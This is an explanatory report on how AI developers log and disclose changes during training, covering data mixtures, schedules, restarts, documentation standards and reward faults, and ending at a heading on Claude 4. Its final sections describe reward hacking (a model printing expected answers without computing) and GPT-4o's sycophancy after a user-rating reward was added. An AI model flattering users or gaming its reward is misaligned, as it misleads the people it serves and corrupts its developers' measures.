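# How AI developers record and disclose changes made while a model is being trained

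## What changes while a model is being trained, and what records exist?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They feed it text, measure how badly it predicts that text (the loss), adjust the weights a little to lower the loss, and repeat this for weeks or months. A training run is the whole process from a starting point to a final set of weights, including any restarts. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, usually stored with the optimizer's state (the running averages that the update rule needs to resume training).

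Large training runs rarely go exactly to plan. A dataset runs out, a machine crashes, developers find a better source of text, or a score stops rising and somebody changes a setting. People who later use the model, or compare its test results with a competing model's, usually don't learn about any of this. Whether that matters depends on what changed and at which stage of training.

### The stages of training

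Pretraining takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The developer's main choice is the data mixture, the share of training tokens that comes from each dataset during a given phase. The curriculum is the order in which data or tasks arrive, including any change in mixture or difficulty over time. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the curriculum for a coding model from the software company JetBrains. Across three phases totaling about 10.6 trillion tokens, web text and general knowledge fall from 70% of the mixture to 44% and then 23%, while code rises from 23% to 42% and then 59%.

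The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also changes during the run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a schedule in which the rate rises briefly, stays flat for a long stretch, then falls steeply. During this final phase, called the cooldown or annealing, the loss drops much faster than before. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate along a curve whose length the developer must fix at the start. One advantage of a flat stretch is that the developer can decide later when to stop. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a Tamil model, explains that a short decay can complete training from any checkpoint in that stretch.

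Developers often switch to a more selective data mixture when the learning rate starts to fall. According to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), this is increasingly common, but that does not show that the two changes belong together. Making them at the same time also makes the loss curve harder to interpret. The *Agaram 2.5B* team trained on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 6.5 billion more as the rate decayed. When the decay began, the team also changed the mixture and doubled the length of text that the model reads at once from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The loss dropped, but the team could not tell how much each change had contributed.

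Mid-training is the usual name for a planned stage between general pretraining and the later refinement of behaviour. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), developers adapt the data mixture, the learning rate and the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) during this stage. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens while its context length grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The architecture can also change at this stage. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, describes how the company Cursor continued pretraining an existing model, Kimi-K2.5, on code and in the process added new layers that predict several tokens ahead. Wolfe also warns that authors use "mid-training" and "continued pretraining"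 inconsistently, so two reports with the same stage names may describe different work.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer can change the examples, their proportions and the learning rate, and often tries several versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming a checkpoint. The published weights therefore result from a selection, and the rejected runs are also part of their history.

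In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training pushes it towards attempts that score well. An RL environment is a task with its tools and scoring rule. The score is called the reward signal, and it may come from a program, a learned reward model or a grader, which is a language model that reads and marks outputs. All of these can change during a run, and so can the difficulty of the tasks and the decision about when to stop. A danger specific to this stage is reward hacking, where the model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended. A small fault in a scoring rule can therefore teach the model unwanted behaviour.

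Developers produce a model's published scores with an evaluation harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and scoring rules around a benchmark. The *K2-Horizon* team evaluates its model throughout development and uses the findings to revise later data and training, so an error in the harness can affect decisions about the model itself. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open Swiss model, found such an error. The step that converted their checkpoints for testing silently dropped a setting for position embeddings, which a model uses to keep track of word order. The converted checkpoints scored worse than the originals, so part of an apparent decline in the model came from the conversion.

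### Plans, decisions and defects

The cooldown in *Mellum 2* was planned in advance, even though the last trillion tokens look different from the first. Its developers aligned the boundaries between data phases with the learning-rate schedule, so that the share of code is highest while the learning rate falls.

A mid-course change is any departure from the training or evaluation plan after work has begun, whether deliberate or accidental. For example, a team may swap in a dataset that did not exist when the run started. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports holding the learning rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps, then cutting it to 0.0005 after improvements declined. In the *K2-Horizon* project, reinforcement learning on mathematics caused "entropy collapse" in the smallest model, meaning that its outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated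 mathematics with coding.

Developers sometimes discover defects only after training. Suppose a coding environment rewards a model whenever its program prints the expected answers, and the developer later finds that the model has learned to print them without computing anything. The reward was misconfigured from the first step, though nobody decided to change it. Companies have disclosed real cases of faulty rewards. Defects in data can also be discovered late. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, were accidentally included in the training set. Because of this contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. OpenAI had also deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a mathematics test, in the pretraining mixture. A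 reader could not have determined from the scores alone which inclusion was deliberate.

Some departures involve neither a decision nor a bug in the ordinary sense. Near the end of the cooldown of the 70-billion-parameter *Apertus 1.5* model, a few datasets ran out, the remaining ones filled the gap, and the loss crept up slightly as the effective mixture moved away from its target. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small model for ordinary processors, puts a number on such drift. Its developers compared the share of each source they had intended, $p_i$, with the share the model actually saw, $q_i$, and added up the absolute differences in percentage points:

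$$D=\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

The developers had set a limit of 10.0 on $D$ in advance. Near the end, training stopped and resumed from a checkpoint without the optimizer's state, and the last 4.8 billion tokens came from a slightly smaller copy of the corpus. These changes raised $D$ from 9.94 to 10.42. No single source was off by more than 0.24 points, and the developers call the loss of the optimizer's state mild because the learning rate was already low. The effect on the model was probably small, but the overshoot became something to report because the limit had been set before the result was known.

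Telling a planned change from one made during training requires a dated plan. The overview of *K2-Horizon* describes 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining in two phases, "the second with an updated data mix", which could mean either kind of change. Ettinger and colleagues record that the smaller Olmo 3 model began on a learning-rate curve designed for 5 trillion tokens, and that they stretched the curve's second half to reach 5.93 trillion. They cut the larger model's curve short at 5.5 trillion. The stretching looks like a revision made during training, but only a dated plan could confirm that.

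### Four kinds of record

An internal log is whatever the developer keeps for its own use, such as automatic measurements of loss and learning rate, configuration files, and messages between engineers. The most demanding part is the change log, if the developer keeps one. It is a dated record of what somebody changed, what it was before and after, who changed it, why, and with what result. Automatic measurements alone do not provide all of this. They would show the learning rate in *MiniLingua* falling to a fifth of its value at a certain step, but a person had to write down the reason, which was declining improvement.

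Developers choose what to disclose publicly, and normally release it as a summary after the fact. Even when the disclosure is candid, as with Daedalus, readers may still have to take the developer's word for it.

Preregistration means recording a plan or prediction, with a date, before the result is known. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-4. Its researchers fitted the curve $L(C)=aC^b+c$ to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here $L$ is the final loss, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, they predicted its final loss without using partial results from the run. Before training finished, they also registered predictions for HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the loss prediction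 was highly accurate, and the main miss on HumanEval was that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. Registrations of this type record the expected result but not the training recipe, so a developer could meet every prediction after changing the data mixture several times.

Evidence that an outsider can check is rarer. It consists of the data, the code, and checkpoints from before and after a change. *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. Ettinger and colleagues argue for releasing the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and data point rather than only the final model. They count Stanford's Marin among the few other releases that provide data along the way. With two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them, a sceptic with enough computing power could in principle repeat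 that part of the run and check the developer's account of it.

### The documents that carry disclosures

Most public reporting appears in four types of document. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapted the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset explains why the dataset exists, what it contains and how its makers collected it. Later the same year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model, covering the model's intended use and its performance, broken down by groups of people where relevant.

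System cards go back to Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), an announcement aimed partly at everyday users of its products. In the accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) wanted to show how the components of a whole system interact and what data they use. OpenAI later attached a system card to its GPT-4 report that covered risks and the measures against them, and the term has since come to mean the document a developer publishes with a model, outlining its training and reporting its test results. Technical reports grew out of the ordinary research article and have no founding proposal. They range from the K2-Horizon report, which runs past 130 pages and documents its data pipelines, to the GPT-4 report, which omits even the model's size.

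Most of these documents describe the finished model because their designers had its users in mind. Someone choosing between two models for a hospital, for example, wants to know how each performs now. Mitchell and colleagues include a line on the model card for the model's version and its differences from earlier versions, so the card has a place for changes between releases but not for changes between checkpoints. They also accept that details of the training data may be impossible to provide, and say that the card should not require anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not a tool for tracking provenance or versions, and that it does not prove what a dataset contains.

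Published model cards have followed the templates. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten and found that all of them covered the quality of data, training process and results in some form, with an emphasis on capabilities and reliability. The sample is small, and five of the cards came from a set that earlier studies had praised, so the typical card is probably less detailed.

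In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a living document with a changelog, which they call its key difference from other machine-learning documentation. They argue that a series of model cards would not be enough, because cards omit why the designers chose a method, what they expected of it and what evidence would have changed their minds. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) takes up the same design. Both works concern systems already in use, but the argument also applies fairly well to the months before release. The Reward Reports template already includes questions about whether data sources have changed over time and whether the developers hard-coded a curriculum.

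### Why developers keep records, and why they withhold them

Records of training changes help others reproduce a run. Anyone who tried to repeat the Daedalus run from its intended mixture alone would train a slightly different model and have no way of knowing why. The soonest benefit for developers is that the records help them diagnose problems. The Apertus team needed to know about the conversion step to realize that the weights did not account for the whole decline.

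To compare models fairly, readers need to know which checkpoint of each model produced each score. *Olmo 3* states in a footnote to its score tables that the results for a rival model, K2-V2, come from a checkpoint its developers uploaded in January 2026, after the release of Olmo 3. *K2-Horizon* notes that, for the two middle sizes of its small models, the scores on two benchmarks come from later checkpoints, made after a fix for repetitive loops. Without these notes, a reader would attribute all of a model's scores to the same weights.

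The same problem is more serious for safety claims. A safety test applies to the weights tested. Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after the first release and published the result under a new version number, 3.1. If they had kept the same number, earlier test results would have appeared to cover weights that nobody had tested.

Secrecy, expense and the law are reasons against keeping and publishing these records. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models when it withheld GPT-4's architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The argument for secrecy is strongest for the contents of a change log, since a dated list of what a laboratory tried, and what failed, would save a competitor months. Storing checkpoints adds expense. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model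 occupy 758 gigabytes, and its 68 public checkpoints at that size would take up about 50 terabytes. Written explanations also take staff time, and Gebru and colleagues oppose automating them because the process is meant to make people reflect.

Legal exposure is discussed less in this literature, but the datasheet questions show how it arises. They cover whether the people in the data knew of its collection and consented to it, and whether the dataset contains confidential material. Candid answers may become evidence in a claim against the developer, although statutory duties to document give developers a reason to keep such records. Developers can also disclose information without publishing it in full. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific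 value of openness.

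## What do developers publish about changes to data and curriculum?

The fullest public records of large training runs date from 2021 and 2022, when two projects published their engineers' working notes along with the models. Few developers have done so since. Some open projects now write detailed accounts after the run, while most open-weight reports briefly mention one or two changes. Developers of closed models describe their data in general terms.

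### The logbooks of OPT-175B and BLOOM

Between November 2021 and January 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing all its development notes, including a logbook of the day-to-day training, so that other researchers could build on the work and see how much computing power and human labour it had taken. The engineers on call wrote the logbook, which is 114 pages long.

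The accompanying paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), summarizes this diary in less than a page. It reports at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures over two months, and estimates more than 70 automatic restarts from the number of machines replaced. During a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

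Other restarts changed the training settings. Several times the loss diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down, and the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They chose restart points where the loss scalar was at least 1.0 and the activations in the last layer then shrank instead of growing without limit. The loss scalar is a multiplier that keeps tiny gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. The engineers had planned to lower the learning rate steadily over 300 billion tokens, but the paper plots the "empirical" schedule that resulted from these changes.

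The team also tried a simpler optimizer, went back to the old one when progress stalled, and moved to a newer version of its training software partway through. Early in the run, it lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to the logbook for the details. This is a good split because the paper has room for explanations, which the logbook lacks, but not for a list of every restart.

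Basic facts can still be hard to find in a training diary. The notes page *OPT-175B* gives 63 calendar days from the start of training to the end, but Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said 56. The machines were doing useful work for between 52% and 59% of that time, depending on which figure is right. The diary probably explains the difference, but a reader would have to search its 114 pages to find out.

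BLOOM, a multilingual model of almost the same size, was developed even more publicly. BigScience (2022), the open research collaboration behind it, published a page during training with links to live charts, a detailed model card and intermediate checkpoints. BigScience also linked to its "chronicles", an engineering diary of the instabilities and other obstacles it met while preparing the run.

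*BLOOM* (2022) describes the main change to the model's data plan, and the reason for it, in two sentences. The dataset held around 341 billion tokens, and the team planned to train on about that many. During the run, other researchers published revised scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's size and its amount of training data to its loss. In response, the team trained its large models on another 25 billion tokens of repeated data. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, however, lists 350 billion tokens, which matches neither the original amount nor the extended total of about 366 billion.

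The chronicles also record a failure that nobody could have inferred from the finished model. Before BLOOM, the team spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model. After each restart, training progressed a little before the loss diverged again. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, part of Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman's online handbook ML Engineering, attributes this mainly to a 16-bit number format with too small a range and to data containing a lot of garbage. For BLOOM, the team changed the number format, cleaned the data much more thoroughly and added a normalization step after the embedding layer. The loss then spiked only once and recovered within 200 steps. Because the team made all three changes together, nobody can tell how much the cleaner data contributed.

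Few developers have published training logbooks. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the six public ones that Bekman and Foreman knew of in February 2024. BigScience kept two of them. The others cover OPT, the Chinese model GLM-130B, an image-and-text model from Hugging Face, and Bloomberg's model for finance, whose "logbook" is a section of a paper. None are from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The list depends on readers' suggestions, so it may be missing a few.

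### Marin 8B: five phases that nobody planned

Stanford's Marin project has revived the practice in another form. After each large run, its developers publish a retrospective that links to the code, charts and discussion threads from the time. They started their first large run, for an 8-billion-parameter model, without knowing the best recipe and expected to change it along the way. They call this the "Tootsie Roll" process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of the previous day's batch into each new one. The developers divided the run into phases only afterward, naming them after animals.

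| Phase | Tokens (trillions) | What the team did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | Trained on 92.6% filtered web text (the DCLM dataset), 6.1% code and 1.3% mathematical and scientific text | DCLM was the best public dataset at the time |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | Kept the data, but raised the batch size and learning rate and simplified the schedule | The team gained access to a new computing cluster |
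| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | Ran a cooldown on roughly 70% web text and code and 30% more selective sources | DCLM was running low |
| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Raised the learning rate again and moved to Nemotron-CC, another web dataset, plus code | More training time became available |
| Starling | 11.1 to 12.75 | Ran a second cooldown on 70% Nemotron-CC and 30% selected sources, some of them new | Time was running out |

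The team mostly changed the data because it was running short, and the schedule because it had gained or lost machine time. The largest switch, into Phoenix, was also one of the most careful. For 2,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens, the developers trained on a blend of the old and new datasets while they raised the learning rate back to ten times its cooled-down value. They expected a large jump in the loss but saw only a small one.

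The retrospective includes much that the table omits. At first the team ran a cooldown of 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to check the model's progress. At step 200,000, one developer worried that the evaluation losses were barely improving and changed this to 2,000 steps in every 20,000. In Ocelot, the team discovered that it had mistakenly used Llama 2's position-embedding settings instead of Llama 3's. It corrected the error after about 2.7 trillion tokens. A brief spike followed, which the developers attribute to the correction, though they did not investigate.

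Side experiments explain another change. While Phoenix was running, the team tested deeper cooldowns on a copy of the model and found that the training loss slowly rose at very low learning rates. Resetting the optimizer and removing a penalty on large weights did not help. Detailed measurements eventually showed that the output layer's weights were growing out of control. A small penalty on the size of the model's raw output scores (a z-loss) stopped the growth, so the team added it to the main run in Starling, the last phase. The main run's log alone would show the new penalty but not the reason for it.

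The retrospective contradicts itself at one point. In the overview, the batch size rises by 50% in Ocelot, while in the detailed account it triples, from 4 to 12 "Mi" tokens per step (one Mi is 1,048,576). Other numbers settle the matter. The developers multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, and

$$0.001\times\sqrt{3}\approx 0.0017,$$

which is the learning rate they report. So the batch size tripled. The developers do warn that they wrote the account after the run and that it may contain minor inaccuracies. A shorter account might have contained the same mistake without the figures needed to catch it.

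Marin's permanent checkpoints record training in less detail than its written account does. Marin kept one every 20,000 steps, or about every 250 billion tokens at 12 Mi tokens per step, and deleted the more frequent temporary ones. The blended transition into Phoenix took a tenth as many tokens, so the policy alone does not guarantee a saved model shortly before and after a short change.

### Marin 32B: loss spikes and a new architecture

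The developers reused most of this recipe for a model with 32 billion parameters. For about 70,000 steps, training went roughly as they expected, but with many more loss spikes, which are abrupt rises that soon fall back. The charts were public, and according to Marin, some outsiders told the team that the run was doomed while others said the spikes looked acceptable. The team was worried enough to intervene, although the usual view is that a spike does little harm if the loss quickly returns to its earlier path.

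It began with the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of data pushes on the weights. Normal values were around 0.2, and much higher ones often came just before a spike. At about step 56,400 the team lowered the maximum from 1.0 to 0.2, and the spikes continued. At about step 72,200 it added a filter on the update itself, the change that the optimizer actually makes to the weights. The filter tracked the average size $\mu$ of the last 128 updates and their standard deviation $\sigma$, and shrank any update larger than

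$$\mu+2\sigma.$$

The team also began skipping some suspicious updates, a method it took from the Olmo code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). These measures may have made the spikes smaller but did not stop them.

Somebody then inadvertently disabled the update filter for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000. The developers think this may have contributed to the worse instability they saw in that stretch. It can't be the whole explanation, since the spikes had begun long before and by step 80,000 occurred even with all the clipping in place. But a reader who knew only the intended settings would wrongly conclude that the filter had been running during those steps and had failed.

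The team next tried to save the run without changing the model. In a restart it called "necromancy", it rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint to give the update filter a valid history. Training was stable for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned. Switching to a newer optimizer, Muon, delayed them slightly, but the loss later began to rise steadily and the team abandoned the attempt.

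The remedy that worked was QK-Norm, which changes how the model computes attention. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. How much token $i$ draws on token $j$ depends on a score called the attention logit,

$$z_{ij}=\frac{\langle q_i,k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors in numbers. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. As earlier work cited in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found, very large logits push nearly all the weight onto a single token, and this destabilizes training. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the multiplication. In its plainest form each vector then has a norm of $\sqrt{d}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. With 128 numbers per vector, as the dimensions of Marin's model imply, that limit is about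 11. For comparison, the 540-million-parameter models in the noisy-data study diverged when their largest logits reached around 1,800.

Many models, including the Qwen3 design that Marin adopted, also learn a scaling factor after the normalization, which loosens the limit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that these factors caused attention to collapse in their small model, so they left the factors out. QK-Norm with learned factors therefore gives strong but incomplete protection.

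Marin's developers loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the Qwen3 architecture, which had the same dimensions plus QK-Norm, and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers had to adjust, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes then disappeared. The restart also refreshed the learning-rate schedule, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But the spikes had returned after the necromancy restart, which began from the same point without QK-Norm, so the architecture is the most likely reason for the improvement. The developers had considered using QK-Norm from the start but, in what they call hubris, decided against it because their 8-billion-parameter run and a trial at 70 billion had been stable without it.

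How the team counted the discarded work affects the headline figure. Marin puts the final model at about 6.437 trillion tokens, which is the sum of three stretches:

$$2.679+2.684+1.074=6.437.$$

The total of 6.437 trillion tokens covers the original run up to step 80,000, the QK-Norm run up to step 160,000, and the final cooldown. It excludes the diagnostic restarts and a first cooldown of another 1.074 trillion tokens, which the team abandoned after finding test questions in the cooldown data, among other faults. The total is correct for the tokens that shaped the final weights, but the project processed about 7.5 trillion, so the total understates the training work by roughly 15%.

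The token count for the discarded restarts is doubtful. The retrospective reports about 0.02 trillion tokens for some 2,000 steps, but at the batch size then in use, 2,000 steps come to about 0.067 trillion. The figure for the original run follows exactly from the published steps and batch sizes, including a period when the team had three groups of chips instead of four and had to reduce the batch size. The developers seem to have kept more careful records of the training they kept than of the training they discarded.

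### Olmo, SmolLM3 and datasets that won't stay still

Ai2 releases the data and checkpoints for its Olmo models but gives less information about its decisions. For example, it doesn't say when it decided to stretch Olmo 3's learning-rate curve. Marin's retrospectives are more informative about decisions because they describe the options the team rejected.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is closer to Marin's approach. It describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and opens with a complaint that published research shows only what worked. The main restart it reports came after about a trillion tokens, when the model was scoring worse than the team expected from its smaller predecessor's results. The developers traced the problem to tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each of the model's large tables of weights across several chips. A bug had given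 each chip the same random seed, so pieces of a table that should have had different starting values had the same ones. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from the beginning because the initial weights were faulty.

Marin and Hugging Face used the word "restart" for very different events. Marin changed the architecture but kept what the model had learned over 80,000 steps, whereas Hugging Face discarded what its model had learned and trained the same architecture again. When OPT's engineers restarted, they mostly just replaced broken machines. A disclosure that a run "restarted three times" is close to useless unless it also gives the checkpoint from which training resumed and what changed.

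Developers also change data for reasons other than fixing problems. *Olmix* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at Ai2, notes that developers add, remove, split and revise datasets throughout a model's development. Most methods for choosing what percentage of the mixture each dataset should make up assume that the list of datasets is fixed, so each revision makes the chosen percentages out of date. Recalculating them takes a lot of compute because it usually means training many small models on different mixtures.

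Olmix keeps the old ratios between the datasets that a revision did not change. Suppose a mixture is 60% web text, 30% code and 10% scientific papers, and the developers replace the code dataset. They can leave web text and papers in their old ratio of six to one and search only for the best new share of code. Over a sequence of five updates modelled on real development, this reuse matched the performance of recomputing the whole mixture each time, with 74% less computing power. It also beat training without any mixing method by 11.6% on test tasks.

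Some percentages in a mixture built this way come from the latest search, and others come from a search several revisions earlier. A table of final percentages doesn't show this. To understand why the share of web text is six times that of papers, a reader would need to know which version of the datasets the developers had when they set that ratio.

### Open-weight reports

Most developers who release weights publish a technical report rather than a retrospective, and disclose changes to the data briefly. Meta, for example, released a whole logbook in 2022, but its 2024 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, covers data changes in a few lines, without percentages or dates. The report describes a family whose largest member trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Meta disclosed that it had adjusted the data mixture several times during pretraining. It increased the share of non-English text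 and of mathematics, added more recent web pages late in the run, and cut back on sources it had come to regard as lower in quality. The report is precise about hardware, recording 466 interruptions over 54 days.

Reports from other developers often describe a procedure for handling problems but not each occasion when it was used. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports nine loss spikes. The developers responded to a spike by returning to the last checkpoint before it and skipping a billion tokens of data. A reader can estimate that about nine billion tokens were skipped but can't tell which ones. The developers also found that many web-based monitoring tools record only a sample of the measurements, which can hide a spike entirely, so they built their own viewers.

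Some teams have automated the response to spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling models, describes a system that skips the update when it detects a spike and randomly reinserts the same data into later batches. All the data eventually gets used, so the mixture hardly changes, but the curriculum does change because the order of the data now depends on what happened during the run. Since no person decides on each change, only an automatically generated log could list them all.

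More recent reports often describe individual defects more openly. JetBrains traced two spikes at the start of its Mellum 2 run to sequences with little variety, such as a single token repeated through the whole context. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, the team then filtered out any sample with fewer than 82 different tokens, which is 1% of the context length. It also found duplicate samples. The preparation software had sorted samples by a hash, a short code calculated from their content, so identical samples landed next to each other and in about the same place in each of the 16 equal parts of a phase. The loss dipped 16 times per phase as the model trained on text it had just seen. Removing the duplicates from data already prepared would have been difficult, and the team chose to leave them in.

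This disclosure is unusually useful because the developers changed nothing, so a log limited to changes would omit the duplicates. Anyone trying to reproduce the loss curve needs to know about them. The report explains what happened and why, but it doesn't measure how the duplicates affected the finished model.

How fully developers can report a failure also depends on what they saved. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single eight-GPU machine, includes a chapter that sorts failures by the assumption each one broke. The developers argue that crashes are less dangerous than faults that leave a plausible checkpoint and loss, because everybody notices a crash. Saved logs and checkpoints support some of their accounts, but they had to reconstruct others from records of training sessions because nobody had put the relevant files into permanent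 storage.

### Closed models and transparency scores

Developers of closed models publish little about changes to their training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) lists three broad sources of training data: the public internet, third parties that share data with the company, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It doesn't divide training into phases or give any source's share, so readers can't tell from it whether the data changed during training.

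Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They found extensive detail on some subjects, but a history of changes during training is not among the features they list. GPT-5's documentation has extensive sections on safety testing, Claude 4.5's reports in detail on subjects from reward hacking to the model's welfare, and Gemini 3's has detailed sections on training data and architecture. They also write that developers rarely update their documents after adjusting training, though this is a general observation, not a measured rate.

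The best-known attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has published since 2023. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator, on how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. For the 2024 edition, the companies supplied much of the information themselves. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in that edition.

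The fall from 58 to 40 somewhat exaggerates the change in behaviour. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. It also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, the low marks for training data fit what the individual documents show.

A company's score depends heavily on the questions asked, as a comparison with the scoring system built by Mamirov and colleagues shows. Their software searched for public documents on 50 models, and three language models judged by majority vote whether each subject was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. xAI scored about 80%, which put it among the leading companies. The two projects measured different things in the same year. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of 100 points to safety evaluation and critical risks, the main subjects of xAI's documents,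 and only 15 to training data.

The scoring system has one point for a model's "version progression" and none for changes made during a run. A developer could earn full marks by describing the final data mixture thoroughly without mentioning the four mixtures before it. Marin's accidental disabling of a filter would not affect its score. Scores of this kind also depend on whether a developer has made a statement and cannot establish that the statement is true, so a company that described a single-phase run in detail would outscore one that admitted in a sentence to having changed the data several times.

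## What have companies disclosed about changes to rewards and RL environments?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publish little about how their data mixtures change, but both have described particular faults in their rewards. Usually someone noticed a model behaving oddly, and the developers then traced the behaviour to a reward. Their accounts therefore describe the behaviour in much more detail than the reward.

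### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later.

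OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately, combine them into one updated model, and evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

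OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody touches the primary signal. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted average,

$$R=(1-w)\,r_1+w\,r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the primary signal, $r_2$ is the users' rating and $w$ is the importance given to that rating. To take invented numbers, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. At $w=0.2$ the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At $w=0.3$ the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68, and training now pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish the real formula or the value of $w$, so outsiders can't tell how large a change it made.

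None of OpenAI's tests stopped the launch. Its standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor way to catch sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the training had gone well.

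By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account of May 2, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

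OpenAI published a detailed account a week after launch, which is fast, though it would have been hard to stay silent about behaviour that anyone could see in the product. OpenAI calls the account an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". It reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal, and doesn't say when the signal entered training. It acknowledges that its release notes had too little information about the changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

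### A dataset missing from Claude 4

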